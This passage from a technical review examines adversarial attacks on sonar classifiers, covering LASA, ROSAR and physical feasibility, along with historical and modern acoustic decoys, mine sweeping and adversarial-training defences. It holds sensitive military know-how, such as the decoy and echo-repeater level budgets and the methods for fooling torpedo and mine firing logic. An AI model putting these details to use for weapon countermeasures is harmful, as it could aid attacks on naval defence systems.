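A side-scan sonar draws one line of its image with each pulse. An echo's delay sets its position along the line, and its strength sets the brightness. As the vehicle moves forward, the lines build up into a picture. The harbour images published in *ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) are 4,168 pixels wide and cover 50 metres on each side of the vehicle, so each pixel represents about 2.4 centimetres, or 32 microseconds of listening. A steady 10-millisecond sound would smear over about 300 pixels.

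An object on the seabed usually produces a bright highlight, where it faces the sonar, and a dark shadow behind it, where no sound reaches the bottom. If the sonar is at height H above a flat seabed and an object of height h is at horizontal distance x, the shadow has length

x · h / (H − h)

With a sonar 10 metres above the seabed, an object half a metre high at a range of 30 metres casts a shadow 1.6 metres long. The shadow can therefore be much longer than the object is high, and it gives a side view of the object's shape. In *A Novel Context-Adaptive Fusion of Shadow and Highlight Regions* (Basha, Kiran and colleagues, 2025), a network that used only shadows classified 86.0 per cent of real sonar images correctly. Using both shadows and highlights raised this to 92.2 per cent, and adjusting their weights for each image raised it to 96.8 per cent.

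The brightness of the seabed depends partly on the angle at which sound hits it, so a slope that faces the sonar returns more sound than one that tilts away. The usual approximation is Lambert's law, which describes a rough surface that scatters sound in all directions. Images also have a grainy texture called speckle, because echoes from many small bumps within one pixel add up with random phases. In fully developed speckle, the amplitude typically varies from pixel to pixel by about half its average.

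A synthetic aperture sonar gets a sharper image by combining pulses sent from many positions. For each point on the seabed, a program calculates how long the echo should take at each position, lines up the recordings to match and adds them. If a point is 50 metres away at its closest, moving the sonar 2 metres along its track from there lengthens the round trip by 8 centimetres, or over five wavelengths at 100 kHz. A false echo with the same delay at every position would therefore blur. An echo repeater answers each pulse as it arrives, so it reproduces most of this variation in delay without any calculation.

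### What an attacker could change

Without access to the sonar's computer, an attacker can change three things:

- The object, by reshaping it, tilting its faces away from the sonar or covering it with material that absorbs sound.
- The seabed around it, for example with rocks or other objects that add highlights and shadows.
- The sound that reaches the receiver, by transmitting carefully timed copies of the pulse.

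The first two need no electronics or timing, but they have to work from whatever direction the sonar approaches. The third can add a highlight or fill in a shadow. It can't easily create a shadow, because a shadow is an absence of echo, and cancelling the seabed's echo would require the same precision as cancelling a ship's noise.

The image processing may give an attacker a way around this. Blanford and Williams scale each image to its brightest pixel and keep only the top 40 dB. If an attacker could add a spot 20 dB brighter than anything else in the image, every pixel more than 20 dB below the old maximum would turn black, which might erase the difference between a shadow and the surrounding seabed.

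### The Lambertian attack

Ma, Jiang and Yu (2023), in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification*, argue that attacks designed for photographs ignore how a sonar image forms. Their Lambertian Adversarial Sonar Attack (LASA) changes the quantities that determine a pixel's brightness, and the pixels follow. It works like this:

1. Use the Lambertian model to split the side-scan image into three parameters.
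2. Calculate how the classifier's loss responds to each pixel, and use the chain rule to carry that gradient back to the parameters.
3. Shift the parameters in the direction that fools the classifier.
4. Redraw the image from the new parameters and give it to the classifier.

One version makes a single change and the other repeats the process. A common form of the Lambertian model shows what happens to one pixel:

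I = Φ · R · cos θ

In the formula I = ΦR cos θ, I is the pixel's brightness, Φ the strength of the sound that arrives, R the reflectivity of the seabed, and θ the angle between the incoming sound and a line at right angles to the surface. (Some versions use cos² θ.) If Φ is 1, R is 0.5 and θ is 60 degrees, the brightness is 0.25. If a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attack might increase R to 0.55 and tilt the surface 5 degrees towards the sonar. The brightness then becomes 0.55 × cos 55° = 0.315, about 26 per cent higher. In a full shadow Φ is zero, so changing R or θ has no effect, but FGSM would change a shadow pixel as much as any other.

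Ma and colleagues tested LASA on their own three-class side-scan dataset. The one-step version reduced the accuracy of ResNet-101, a deep convolutional network, to 7.31 per cent, and the iterative version to 0.00 per cent. Targeted attacks made the network predict the chosen wrong class 97.03 per cent of the time.

Guessing among three equally common classes would score about 33 per cent, so even the single-step attack pushed the network towards wrong answers rather than merely hiding the evidence for the right one. The targeted attack's result shows that the attacker could also choose the error, which would matter if one class were an object a navy was searching for.

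The paper reports that LASA did far better than existing attacks. It compared LASA with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, according to the survey by Aubard and colleagues. A fair ranking would limit every method to the same total change in the pixels, because a step of 0.05 in reflectivity is not the same as a step of 0.05 in brightness. An accuracy of zero also doesn't show that the Lambertian model helped, because ordinary PGD reduced one of the ship-noise networks to zero accuracy too.

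### Why a redrawn image is not a physical attack

LASA's changes are expressed in physical terms, but nobody tested them by altering an object or a patch of seabed and imaging it again. An attacker who wanted a diver to make these changes would face several problems.

The first is that one image doesn't determine the parameters. Lei, Rajani and colleagues (2025) point out in *PhysDNet* that brightness depends jointly on reflectivity, terrain and the loss of sound along its path. In the example above, the original brightness of 0.25 could also come from a surface that faces the sonar directly and has half the reflectivity. The attack can fool the classifier with either explanation, but only one describes the real seabed.

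If an attack chooses each pixel's slope separately, it may produce a combination of slopes that no real surface could have. A real bump would also block sound, so the image would need a shadow of the right length, which the formula for a single pixel doesn't produce.

The changes may be too fine to build. In the harbour images, tilting one 2.4-centimetre patch by 5 degrees raises one edge by about 2 millimetres. The sonar's wavelength at 900 kHz is 1.7 millimetres, so such a change would also alter the speckle in ways that Lambert's law doesn't predict. Every angle would also change if the vehicle passed on a different course.

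Radar researchers have had the same argument. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images from many positions, much as synthetic aperture sonar does, and its target classifiers have received more attention from attackers. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) objects to pixel attacks because the attacker would have to break into the radar system, which it calls "hardly feasible". *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) instead simulates a few reflecting objects near the target, so that the result can guide an attacker in placing real ones. Much like LASA, the On-Target Scatterer Attack, which *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses as a test, changes scattering parameters and passes them through a model of the radar image.

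Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, call attacks "pseudo physics adversarial examples" if they consider how a target scatters radar but not how the radar forms its image. By that standard, LASA is a pseudo-physical attack. It might still suggest which surface changes are worth trying, but its success rates apply only to edited files.

### An attack on a harbour-wall detector

ROSAR's attacks are also digital, but the study measures how small a change to an image can be and still succeed. It attacks a detector that draws boxes around harbour walls in side-scan images, which a small underwater vehicle collected while surveying the port of Leixões in Portugal. The detector gives each box a confidence score and a class, and an attack succeeds if it pushes the score below a threshold or changes the class.

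In the main attack, PGD may raise or lower every pixel by a fraction ε of its own brightness. For each box, the program searches for the smallest ε that works, starting with a range of 0 to 8 per cent and halving it five times, with a two-minute limit for PGD at each value. The smallest ε that worked had a mean of 1.07 per cent and a median of 0.73 per cent.

Changes this small are hard to see and almost impossible to produce at sea. Speckle alone makes the amplitude vary by about 50 per cent, and the speckle pattern would change if the vehicle returned on a slightly different track. The attacker would have to know the pattern in advance, as in the submarine simulation. Saving the image in whole levels from 0 to 255 could also remove some of the changes. At the median ε, any pixel darker than about 68 changes by less than half a level, so rounding would restore its original value.

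A second attack can only darken randomly chosen rows of the image, imitating the black lines that appeared when storm waves lifted the sonar out of the water. Darkening the rows by at most 7 per cent on average was enough for the attack to work, and the median was under 5 per cent. The detector found 82 per cent of the marked boxes in clean images and 74 per cent in images from real storms, although the stormy images were also taken at a lower frequency and longer range. Real black lines remove far more of the image than the attack does, yet the detector still found most of the walls, so the damage from the attack seems to depend on how the program calculates the darkening.

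Aubard and colleagues acknowledge that both attacks target only the box with the highest confidence, while a detector of this type proposes many. A successful attack on that box doesn't necessarily hide the wall, because another box might still mark it.

The team also computed a patch, a small pattern that covers part of the image, using a different detector trained on the same harbour data. They pasted it over the marked locations to test whether it would also fool the original detector. They report the effect of retraining on the patched images, but not how often the patch fooled the original detector. They did not build a real patch, which would have to be a textured panel or a carefully timed sound.

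### Raw echoes, forward-looking sonar and mines

Aubard and colleagues' survey found only four papers on adversarial methods for sonar as of December 2024. They are LASA, ROSAR, the 2023 study of ship noise, and *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (2020), which generates difficult examples to train a detector rather than proposing an attack. A limited search of later work up to 2026 found no published attack on raw active-sonar echoes, forward-looking sonar or mine-recognition networks.

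The closest parallel to an attack on raw echoes uses millimetre-wave radio. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) examines attacks that add a signal before a program forms the image. The attacks could conceal a target or replace it with a false one, and with moderately increased power (10 dB) they could blank the image. In many cases the attack needed about as much power as the sensing signal or slightly more. Imaging programs that used machine learning were harder to fool than classical ones. A sonar attack might behave differently, because water is a less predictable medium and a matched filter would suppress much of any sound that didn't resemble the sonar's pulse.

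A forward-looking sonar refreshes its image as the vehicle approaches, so a disguise would have to work at many distances and angles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list multipath, absorption by the target's material and reflections from nearby boundaries among the things that degrade these images. An attacker could influence the last two with a coating or a nearby reflector, but natural degradation doesn't show that a particular coating would produce a particular wrong answer.

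Such attacks would matter most in mine recognition. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024) draws on experience of using automatic recognition with side-scan sonar to counter mines. Mines are also easier to modify than ships, since whoever lays one can choose its shape and position. Researchers could start with Basha and colleagues' simulated images of ships, planes and three kinds of mine (truncated cone, cylinder and sphere). Changing the three-dimensional model and redrawing it from many directions could avoid the inconsistent slopes and missing shadows of an edited picture.

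An attack that succeeds in simulation would still need a physical test, because networks can detect differences between simulated and real sonar images. Blanford and Williams trained 14 small networks to tell the two apart. The networks did this very well or perfectly when the images showed spheres on a bare board. Adding a measured background of plastic pellets made the task harder for most of them. An attack computed in simulation might depend on some of the artificial features that these networks detected.

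Their equipment would also suit the test. A loudspeaker and four microphones move along a 5-metre laboratory track to make synthetic aperture images in air. The wavelength at 20 kHz in air is 1.7 centimetres, the same as at about 88 kHz in water. A researcher could machine a modified target, place it on the pellets and image it repeatedly, moving it and sweeping the pellets between runs. Imaging an unmodified target and one with random changes of the same size would show whether any effect came from the calculated changes.

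## Acoustic decoys and signature emulators

Navies have used sound to mislead sonar, torpedoes and mines since the Second World War. An acoustic decoy draws attention away from a real vessel, and a signature emulator reproduces the characteristic sound or echo of a particular kind of vessel. Unlike computed perturbations, these devices have long been used at sea. Most are loud, and many work without detailed knowledge of the receiver.

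### Bubbles that return an echo

In 1942 German U-boats began to carry a bubble decoy called Bold. Crews called its launcher the Pillenwerfer, or "pill thrower", and the name is often used for the decoy too. The U-boat ejected a canister of calcium hydride about 10 centimetres across, which reacted with seawater to produce hydrogen:

CaH₂ + 2H₂O → Ca(OH)₂ + 2H₂

A valve held the canister about 30 metres down, where it bubbled for 20 to 25 minutes. Gas is far easier to compress than water, so a cloud of bubbles reflects sound strongly. The *ASW Glossary*, compiled from wartime American usage, lists the device as a "submarine bubble target" that produced false echoes.

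The cloud had no propulsion, so it drifted and its echo hardly changed in pitch. When a submarine approaches a sonar at 3 metres a second, the echo of a 20 kHz pulse comes back 80 Hz higher (2fv/c, because the motion shifts the frequency on the way out and on the way back). Weapons and Warfare, a popular history website, reports that the decoy tricked only inexperienced operators. This is weak evidence, but it fits the physics. A later German decoy, Sieglinde, used electric motors to travel at 6 knots and rose and dived like a submarine.

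Modern navies also release bubbles to screen a ship from homing torpedoes. Zhang and Dong (2023), who work at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, write in *Study on Key Performance and Operational Applications of Underwater Acoustic Countermeasure UUV* that these screens work poorly and can even guide a torpedo to the ship.

### Noisemakers and the torpedo's rule

In September 1943, U-boats began firing the T-5, a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. It compared the sound levels in a left and a right channel, and if one exceeded the other by a set amount, the rudder swung hard over to the louder side. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of a US Navy report on the submarine war, explains how Allied analysts worked out what would mislead the torpedo.

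In one of the chapter's examples, a source on the right produces −12 dB in the left channel and +2 dB in the right. A source on the left that is 10 dB louder produces +8 dB in the left channel and −3 dB in the right. Adding the powers gives 8.0 dB on the left and 3.2 dB on the right. The left channel leads by nearly 5 dB, so under this rule a torpedo with a 3 dB threshold turns left, towards the louder source, whether or not the sound resembles a propeller.

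The Allies already had a suitable noisemaker, which they used to sweep acoustic mines. It had two parallel steel bars that knocked together as water flowed between them, and it was much louder than a ship above 1 kHz. The British towed two of these about 180 metres behind an escort and 90 metres apart, and called the set Foxer. The American version, FXR, used one, and its last wartime model was 20 to 25 dB louder than a typical destroyer escort at 5 kHz.

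Foxer's tow line restricted the ship's manoeuvres. The noise that misled torpedoes also interfered with the ship's own sonar and gave submarine crews early warning that an escort was coming.

### A wartime surrogate model

The analysts had to predict the torpedo's behaviour before they had one to examine. Much depended on how well it picked up sound from behind, because it could run over the noisemaker and carry on towards the ship. If its hydrophones picked up nothing from that direction, a louder noisemaker would not turn it back. The British towed two noisemakers abreast so that when the torpedo passed over one, the other would still be off to its side.

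In autumn 1943 a prisoner described the nose of an earlier model, the T-4, and the Allies built a copy of its hydrophones. The copy was most sensitive near 5 kHz, and its sensitivity in every direction was within 28 dB of the maximum. The analysts thought that one version of the T-5 probably had the same pattern. In June 1944 the US Navy captured a U-boat with two T-5s aboard. Their hydrophones were most sensitive at 27.5 kHz, and their sensitivity astern was 42 dB below the maximum.

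The copy had served as a surrogate model, and it was badly wrong about both the T-5's frequency and its directional sensitivity. The frequency error did no harm because the noisemaker's advantage over the ship grew with frequency, reaching about 30 dB at 27.5 kHz. The directional error could have been serious, because a torpedo halfway between the ship and the noisemaker, with the ship in its most sensitive direction and the noisemaker astern, would have received the ship 12 dB more strongly.

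That October the US Navy observed 20 runs with the captured torpedoes, and the noisemakers gave good protection. The torpedoes weaved so widely that none passed directly over a noisemaker. One torpedo fired from 11 degrees off the bow still hit the ship, which lay on its path to the noisemaker.

Analysts could explain the weaving only after the war. Peaks were about 14 dB above the average (root-mean-square) level in ship noise and about 20 dB above it in the clatter of the pipes. With ship noise, the torpedo's electronics moved the rudder when the channels differed by only 2 or 3 dB. With loud pipe noise, they needed a difference of over 12 dB, which the hydrophones didn't produce at any bearing. The torpedo therefore kept turning until the noisemaker was far enough to one side for the received sound to weaken.

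When tried in water on the real receiver, the noise disrupted that particular machine through a property unrelated to resembling a ship, although nobody had designed it to do so. The analysts concluded that without the weave they could not have recommended a quieter noisemaker, which would still have been about 20 dB louder than the ship.

By the end of the war in Europe, the Allies had attributed 51 hits to the T-5, 32 of them on anti-submarine ships. Seven of those 32 ships were towing noisemakers, and 22 probably had no countermeasure. These counts don't give a success rate, because the Allies had no record of most misses. U-boat crews reportedly had orders not to fire a T-5 near a noisemaker unless they were almost in the target's wake. If they obeyed, the noisemakers also prevented some shots.

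Germany developed a new torpedo to counter Foxer but surrendered before testing was complete. The preface to the full American volume, *Report No. 51*, describes a "continual interplay of measures and countermeasures" in which few conclusions stay valid for long.

### Later torpedo decoys

After the war the US Navy replaced Foxer with Fanfare, which sounded more like a propeller. In the AN/SLQ-25 Nixie, used on American and allied warships, a signal generator on the ship feeds a towed body that emits simulated propeller and engine noise. To mislead torpedoes that use active sonar, the Nixie also amplifies and returns their pulses.

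Zhang and Dong list the drawbacks of each kind of decoy. They estimate that a towed decoy halves the ship's manoeuvrability, and it works poorly if the torpedo comes from the wrong direction. A floating decoy runs out quickly, and a self-propelled one is slower than most torpedoes and has less range. They also reproduce the results of an older simulation in which a louder decoy lowered the chance of an attack on the ship to about 60 per cent, after which extra loudness made little difference.

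Some decoys act on the torpedo's decision procedure. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Ultra Maritime for MK3 and MK4 torpedo defense countermeasures* (2026) covers a $59.6 million US order for two expendable models. The MK3 emits programmed noise, jamming or decoy sounds. The MK4 makes a torpedo repeatedly restart its check of the target. An older American design switches on a row of transducers in sequence, so the source seems to move across the torpedo's path, and then goes silent. The torpedo treats the silence as a miss and begins a new search. Like adversarial attacks, the MK4 and the older design exploit how a particular type of machine reaches its decision, but they rely on conspicuous sounds and a rule that engineers can write down.

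### Imitating a whole submarine

Mason's *Acoustic decoy* (1960), a US Navy patent filed in November 1945, describes most of the parts of a modern submarine emulator. The decoy is shaped like a torpedo, and its casing doubles as a loudspeaker. A loop of steel tape plays recorded submarine noise. A hydrophone picks up sonar pulses, and a second transducer sends them back as strong echoes. The decoy moves at about the speed of a submerged submarine, which gives its sound a realistic Doppler shift. It travels some distance before switching on, while the real submarine keeps as quiet as it can.

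The loudspeaker was meant to emit 2.5 watts of sound, which Mason describes as far more than a real submarine emits. That is a source level of about 175 dB if the sound radiates equally in all directions. The strongest interferer in the earlier level budget, beside a 160 dB ship, needed 140 dB, which is less than 1/3,000 of the loudspeaker's power.

The US Navy began using the mobile submarine simulator (MOSS), a vehicle 10 inches in diameter with no warhead, in 1976. It reproduced the echo and the recorded sound of the submarine that launched it. An opponent would then have to work out which of several contacts with the same signature was real. American ballistic-missile submarines carried MOSS until the mid-1990s.

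Most emulators in use today are probably training targets. The US Navy's *MK 39 Expendable Mobile Anti-Submarine Warfare Training Target (EMATT)* (2023) describes a 22-pound device, 36 inches long, that an aircraft can drop through its sonobuoy launcher. It produces steady tones, broadband noise and active transmissions, repeats sonar pulses, and follows a programmed course. The Navy has bought over 30,000 since the 1980s. According to Shephard Media's *US Navy places major ASW training target order*, a contract with Saab could extend production to 2032. In iDEX's *Expendable Mobile ASW Training Target (EMATT)*, India has asked its industry for a similar target that also has a magnetic signature.

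Small emulators have difficulty producing strong low-frequency sound. Navy SBIR's *Wideband Acoustic Signature Capability* (2015), a summary of a research proposal, notes that the EMATT's transducer can reach only limited levels at low frequencies. By the volume formula used earlier for transducers, a 160 dB tone at 8 Hz would need a volume swing of nearly 700 cubic centimetres, about 6 per cent of the device's total volume.

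A larger emulator does better, but not at every frequency. GeoSpectrum's *PAT* describes a towed target for training. According to the company, the tow body weighs 120 kilograms, and the target can emit up to ten tones at once between 10 Hz and 2 kHz, at source levels up to 160 dB. Ten tones would be enough for two machinery lines and several multiples of a blade rate, but the 8 Hz blade rate in the earlier cargo-ship example is just below the 10 Hz limit.

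### What makes an imitation convincing

A recording of a ship isn't the ship's signature. As *SIRAMIS Preliminary analysis of acoustic and seismic ship signatures* (2024), a European Defence Agency project paper, explains, the received sound also depends on the path to the sensor and on the background noise. If s(t) is the ship's own sound and h₁ the channel to the recording hydrophone, an emulator that replays the recording through a new channel h₂ delivers

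h₂ ∗ h₁ ∗ s(t)

The listener receives two sets of reflections, one of them from a different location. Ship classifiers tolerate ordinary reflections fairly well, so this may not affect a network much. It could affect an analyst's depth estimate if the analyst relies on the interference pattern.

The signature also changes with speed, operating mode and direction. If a decoy plays tones recorded at 10 knots while it moves at 5, the propeller rate in the recording suggests a higher speed than the decoy's track shows.

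An echo repeater must also transmit at the right source level, which equals the sonar's source level minus the one-way transmission loss, plus the target strength of the object it imitates. For the hypothetical 220 dB sonar used earlier, imitating a 10 dB target requires 156 dB at 5 kilometres and 170 dB at 1 kilometre, assuming spherical spreading. A repeater with a fixed output would therefore seem to change size as the sonar approached. GeoSpectrum's target lets users choose a target strength from 0 to 20 dB and can repeat echoes at up to 175 dB. With the target strength set to 20 dB, its echo would be too weak against the 220 dB sonar at distances below about 1.8 kilometres.

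A submarine's length is harder to fake. If a 100-metre submarine points at the sonar, echoes from its near and far ends can arrive up to 133 milliseconds apart. A single copy of a 10-millisecond pulse lasts only 10 milliseconds, so the repeater has to send several copies with different delays and strengths, and change the delays as its simulated hull turns.

### Sweeping mines with a false ship

An influence mine contains a simple classifier. The mine measures the sound, magnetic field or pressure of passing ships, filters out the background and explodes if the result satisfies its firing rule. FAS's *Influence Mines*, a US Navy course slide, describes acoustic mine sensors as directional, selective in frequency and often triggered by several frequencies together. Influence sweeps set off such mines by simulating a ship's signature, according to *Mechanical Minesweeping*, a page from a US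 Navy training manual. Sweeping is physical access in the strict sense, because the crew never touch the mine or alter its rule.

A crew can sweep for mines in two modes. In mine-setting mode, they know or assume the mine's firing rule and produce a signal that satisfies it. In target-setting mode, they imitate the ship that will pass later.

Suppose a hypothetical mine explodes when the sound in band A and the sound in band B both rise above certain levels within ten seconds. A crew who know this can emit just those two bands at the right times and strengths. The result might sound nothing like a ship, and it might fail on a mine that uses band C. If they don't know the rule, they can instead reproduce the sound of a particular ferry in all three bands. If the imitation is good, it sets off every mine that the ferry would have set off before the ferry arrives, and any mines left are not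 a danger to that ferry.

The first approach resembles a white-box attack, while the second needs no model of the classifier. *The Shift in Mine Warfare*, a page by the Norwegian company H. Henriksen, advertises an uncrewed sweep, HEMLIS, that operators can tune to simulate specific vessels, but it gives no trial results. A simulation for the Royal Netherlands Navy calculates how the signatures of ships and sweeps travel through the water to a mine.

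Minesweeping is the closest parallel to an attack on a sonar classifier, but it is easier in three ways. The sweep usually passes fairly close to the mine, so the sound travels through much less water. It can be as loud as a ship because it is meant to trigger a response, not conceal one. Success is also obvious because the mine explodes. If nothing explodes, the crew learns less, because there may be no mine, or the mine may be set to ignore the first few ships.

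Minelayers can also use decoys. The National Academies' *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) notes that dummy mines, or even empty barrels, complicate clearance because crews must find and classify each one. A barrel produces a real echo and shadow, so it can mislead a sonar operator or a neural network without any electronics.

### Uncrewed decoys and generated noise

Companies have begun to offer uncrewed underwater vehicles as decoys. Lockheed Martin's *LampreyMMAUV* advertises a vehicle that can collect intelligence, launch drones and create "virtual decoys" to draw opponents off target. The company's *What's Next for LampreyMMAUV?* (2026) dates the vehicle's unveiling to February 2026 and describes its part in Lanternfish, a US Navy seabed warfare exercise. Neither page explains what the virtual decoys emit or reports a test of them against sonar.

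Another company used the same exercise to test sensors against such vehicles. According to its press release, reprinted in Naval News as *Ultra Maritime Tests Integrated ASW and Counter-UUV Sonar System* (2026), a passive sonar detected uncrewed vehicles and an active sonobuoy located them. A vehicle carrying a decoy or an interferer must therefore hide its own noise and echo. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2026) says fully autonomous underwater drones are still at an "embryonic stage" for operational use.

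Zhang and Dong propose swarms of uncrewed decoys that operate far from the ships they protect. Some would lure torpedoes away, some would drown out the torpedoes' sonar, and others would approach the torpedoes and detonate them. The decoys would use deep learning to imitate a ship's sound more accurately. For minesweeping, they suggest that each vehicle tow a dummy that emits the ship's signature, so that an exploding mine is less likely to destroy the vehicle. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment with generated noise.

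A Chinese study covered by NextGen Defense generated false signatures to train a torpedo's recognition system rather than to equip a decoy. The researchers, from the Chinese navy's armament department and a state shipbuilder, first modelled the bubbles and turbulence that decoys produce. They then used a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates false signatures and another learns to detect them. The final classifier separated real targets from decoys with an average accuracy of 92.2 per cent. Against advanced decoys, the detection rate rose from about 61 to over 80 per cent. The article doesn't mention a test at sea, and a classifier trained on generated decoys may have learned patterns specific to the generator.

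A decoy's designer could use the same technique. The generator learns to produce whatever the other network classifies as real, which may include faint details that a person would never notice and a different classifier would ignore. Its output would then be partly an imitation and partly a perturbation, much like the sounds in the concept-based audio attack. An ordinary synthesiser avoids this by building the sound from known parts, and it could in principle use the three-part formula for ship noise in *From Signals to Evidence*.

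### Decoys compared with computed perturbations

| | Decoy or emulator | Computed perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| What it emits | Ship-like sound, loud noise or copies of a sonar pulse | Whatever sound changes a network's answer |
| How loud it is | Usually as loud as the real vessel, or louder | 20 to 26 dB below the submarine in the published examples |
| Knowledge of the classifier | None for a good imitation, the general rule for a noisemaker | The network's weights, or a surrogate that makes similar errors |
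| Effect on a human | An emulator should deceive an operator, but Foxer would not | An operator should ideally notice nothing |
| What may expose it | Wrong Doppler shift, simple echo, or two identical contacts | A second source at a different bearing or depth |

The last FXR had at least 10,000 times the acoustic power of the interferer in Bassett and colleagues' examples, when each is measured relative to the vessel it accompanied.

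A difference in bearing can weaken an interferer but not a decoy. A decoy is supposed to move away from the real vessel, so it can still work if a hydrophone array shows it as a separate contact. At 5 kilometres, a decoy 100 metres to one side of its submarine differs from it in bearing by about 1 degree, and the difference grows as the two move apart. An interferer has to change how the submarine itself is classified. If an array separates the two sounds, the classifier can process the submarine's sound without most of the interference.

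The difference between decoys and adversarial perturbations is greater in active sonar. A perturbation must match the delay of an existing echo to within microseconds to alter it, while a repeater only needs to return a plausible echo from somewhere in the water.

### How far the analogy goes

Decoys are good evidence that an attacker can deliver a chosen sound at sea. A 10-kilogram EMATT can emit submarine-like tones in water its designers never measured, and navies have found it useful enough to buy tens of thousands. But the crews who track it know it's a training target, and the Navy's page doesn't report how often an operator or an automatic classifier mistakes it for a submarine.

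The torpedo trials lend the analogy a little more support. They show that one type of sound can still trigger a peculiar response in a machine after travelling through water, even when the people making the sound don't know about that response. A neural network has far more parameters than the T-5's amplifier and probably more such peculiarities. Some may be triggered by features as coarse as a steady tone or a regular clatter.

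Decoys rely on coarse acoustic features, which survive propagation best, and transmit them at high power. A faint perturbation computed for one network depends on small changes in many cells of the network's input, and the history of decoys provides no evidence that those changes would persist over a few kilometres.

An emulator is often a better choice for an attacker than an adversarial perturbation. ShipsEar and DeepShip have no class for decoys, so a network trained on either would have to label a good imitation as a ship or, with ShipsEar, as background noise. A perturbation would be worth the effort mainly when an emulator can't drown out the real vessel or draw the listener away from it, or when a loud second contact would reveal the deception.

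A trial in water could measure whether a computed signal misleads a classifier more often than an ordinary recording of another ship. Experimenters would play each through the same transducer, at the same source level and in the same frequency band, while a third vessel passed. They would then compare the classifier's outputs and ask sonar operators what they had noticed. If the recording misled the classifier just as often, the computed signal's only possible advantage would be that operators were less likely to notice it.

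## Defences and ways to expose an attack

Switching to MFCCs or rescaling the input does little on its own to protect a classifier. A defender can train the network to resist perturbations, or check its output against something the attacker finds harder to control, such as the direction the sound comes from. Researchers have tested some of the training methods against computed attacks, but they have tested hardly any of the checks.

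### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst permitted damage to every input. If θ stands for the weights, the program solves

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |dᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Adversarial training combines an inner maximization, which is an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), with an outer minimization, which is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. The program has to repeat the attack as the weights change, so with ten PGD steps per input, it needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

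The toy classifier shows how adversarial training can improve robustness but cause new errors. Its score, 3x₁ − 2x₂, is 0.4 for the cargo ship at (0.60, 0.70), and an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers it by 0.5. Suppose adversarial training changes the score to 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.6. The ship now scores 0.5 and the same attack can lower this by only 0.4, so the ship is still classified correctly. But a fishing vessel at (0.60, 0.95), which the old classifier correctly scored at −0.1, now scores 0.25 and is misclassified as a cargo ship. The new classifier relies less on the second band, which makes it harder to fool but worse at telling these two vessels apart.

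*Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) found the same trade-off with everyday sounds. It tested six networks on four picture-like representations of sound, using five white-box attacks and one black-box attack. Adversarial training considerably reduced accuracy on clean sounds, but it made attacks harder, though still possible, by forcing the attacker to make larger changes.

Adversarial training for a sonar that faces an interferer should search for the worst-case emitted sound, within limits on power and frequency, rather than the worst-case changes to spectrogram cells. This would require simulating underwater acoustic channels throughout training. Nobody appears to have published a ship classifier trained this way.

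### What ROSAR gained and lost

The most complete sonar example is ROSAR, which retrains the harbour-wall detector described earlier. Aubard and colleagues define a safety property for each of their two attacks. The detector should not lose a box or change its class under any permitted change to the pixels, or under any permitted darkening of random rows. Each successful PGD attack is a counterexample to one of these properties, and the program saves the attacked image for retraining.

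This produced 1,017 images that broke the pixel property, 1,462 that broke the dark-row property, and a third set of 151 images with a pasted patch. The team trained the detector further on each set separately and compared the results after 15 rounds. Full adversarial training would have recomputed the attacks as the weights changed. The team instead kept the images fixed during training, then ran new attacks on each retrained detector, which is a much better test than reusing the old images.

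| Retrained on | Boxes found, clean images (%) | False boxes, clean images | Boxes found, storm images (%) | False boxes, storm images | Median pixel change that fools it (%) | Median darkening that fools it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 82 | 76 | 74 | 143 | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Pixel attacks | 54 | 15 | 53 | 32 | 1.37 | Not tested |
| Dark-row attacks | 53 | 24 | 56 | 46 | Not tested | 6.4 |
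| Patches | 39 | 4 | 42 | 18 | 1.00 | 5.4 |

Retraining on pixel attacks nearly doubled the median change an attacker needs, to 1.37 per cent of a pixel's brightness, which is still tiny. Median darkening rose from 4.56 to 6.41 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 1.85%" refers to this rise, not to accuracy.

On the clean images, which contain 248 marked boxes, the detector retrained on pixel attacks missed about 70 that the original had found, but it also produced 61 fewer false boxes. Aubard and colleagues interpret the fall in false boxes as a sign of less overfitting. This trade-off may be acceptable when the target is a harbour wall, but a navy searching for mines would usually prefer extra false alarms to missed mines.

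After retraining, average precision on clean images rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68. Average precision measures a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, so retraining seems to have lowered the confidence scores. A lower threshold might therefore recover many of the missing boxes.

The gain in robustness may also be partly an artefact. The search for the smallest successful attack covers only boxes that the detector reports. If retraining made the detector drop doubtful boxes, the rest would be harder to attack on average even if none had become more robust. Comparing only the boxes found by both the original and retrained detectors would settle this.

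### Smoothness and cleaning

For ship noise, the closest thing to adversarial training is the smoothness regularisation that Xie and colleagues used alongside their removal of near-duplicate clips. They add Gaussian noise to each recording and penalise the network if its answer changes:

loss = cross-entropy on the clean clip + α · [ KL(p, p̃) + KL(p̃, p) ]

Here p and p̃ are the network's probabilities for the clean and noisy clips. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. If noise changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the two KL terms sum to about 0.20. With α = 2, the best value tested, the penalty is 0.39, which exceeds the clean clip's loss of 0.22.

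With mel-spectrograms, this raised accuracy on ShipsEar from 77.1 to 82.8 per cent, and removing near-duplicates as well raised it to 88.8 per cent. Simply adding the noisy clips to the training data gave 77.7 per cent. On DeepShip, accuracy rose less, from 74.9 to 77.1 per cent, or to 78.8 per cent with near-duplicates removed.

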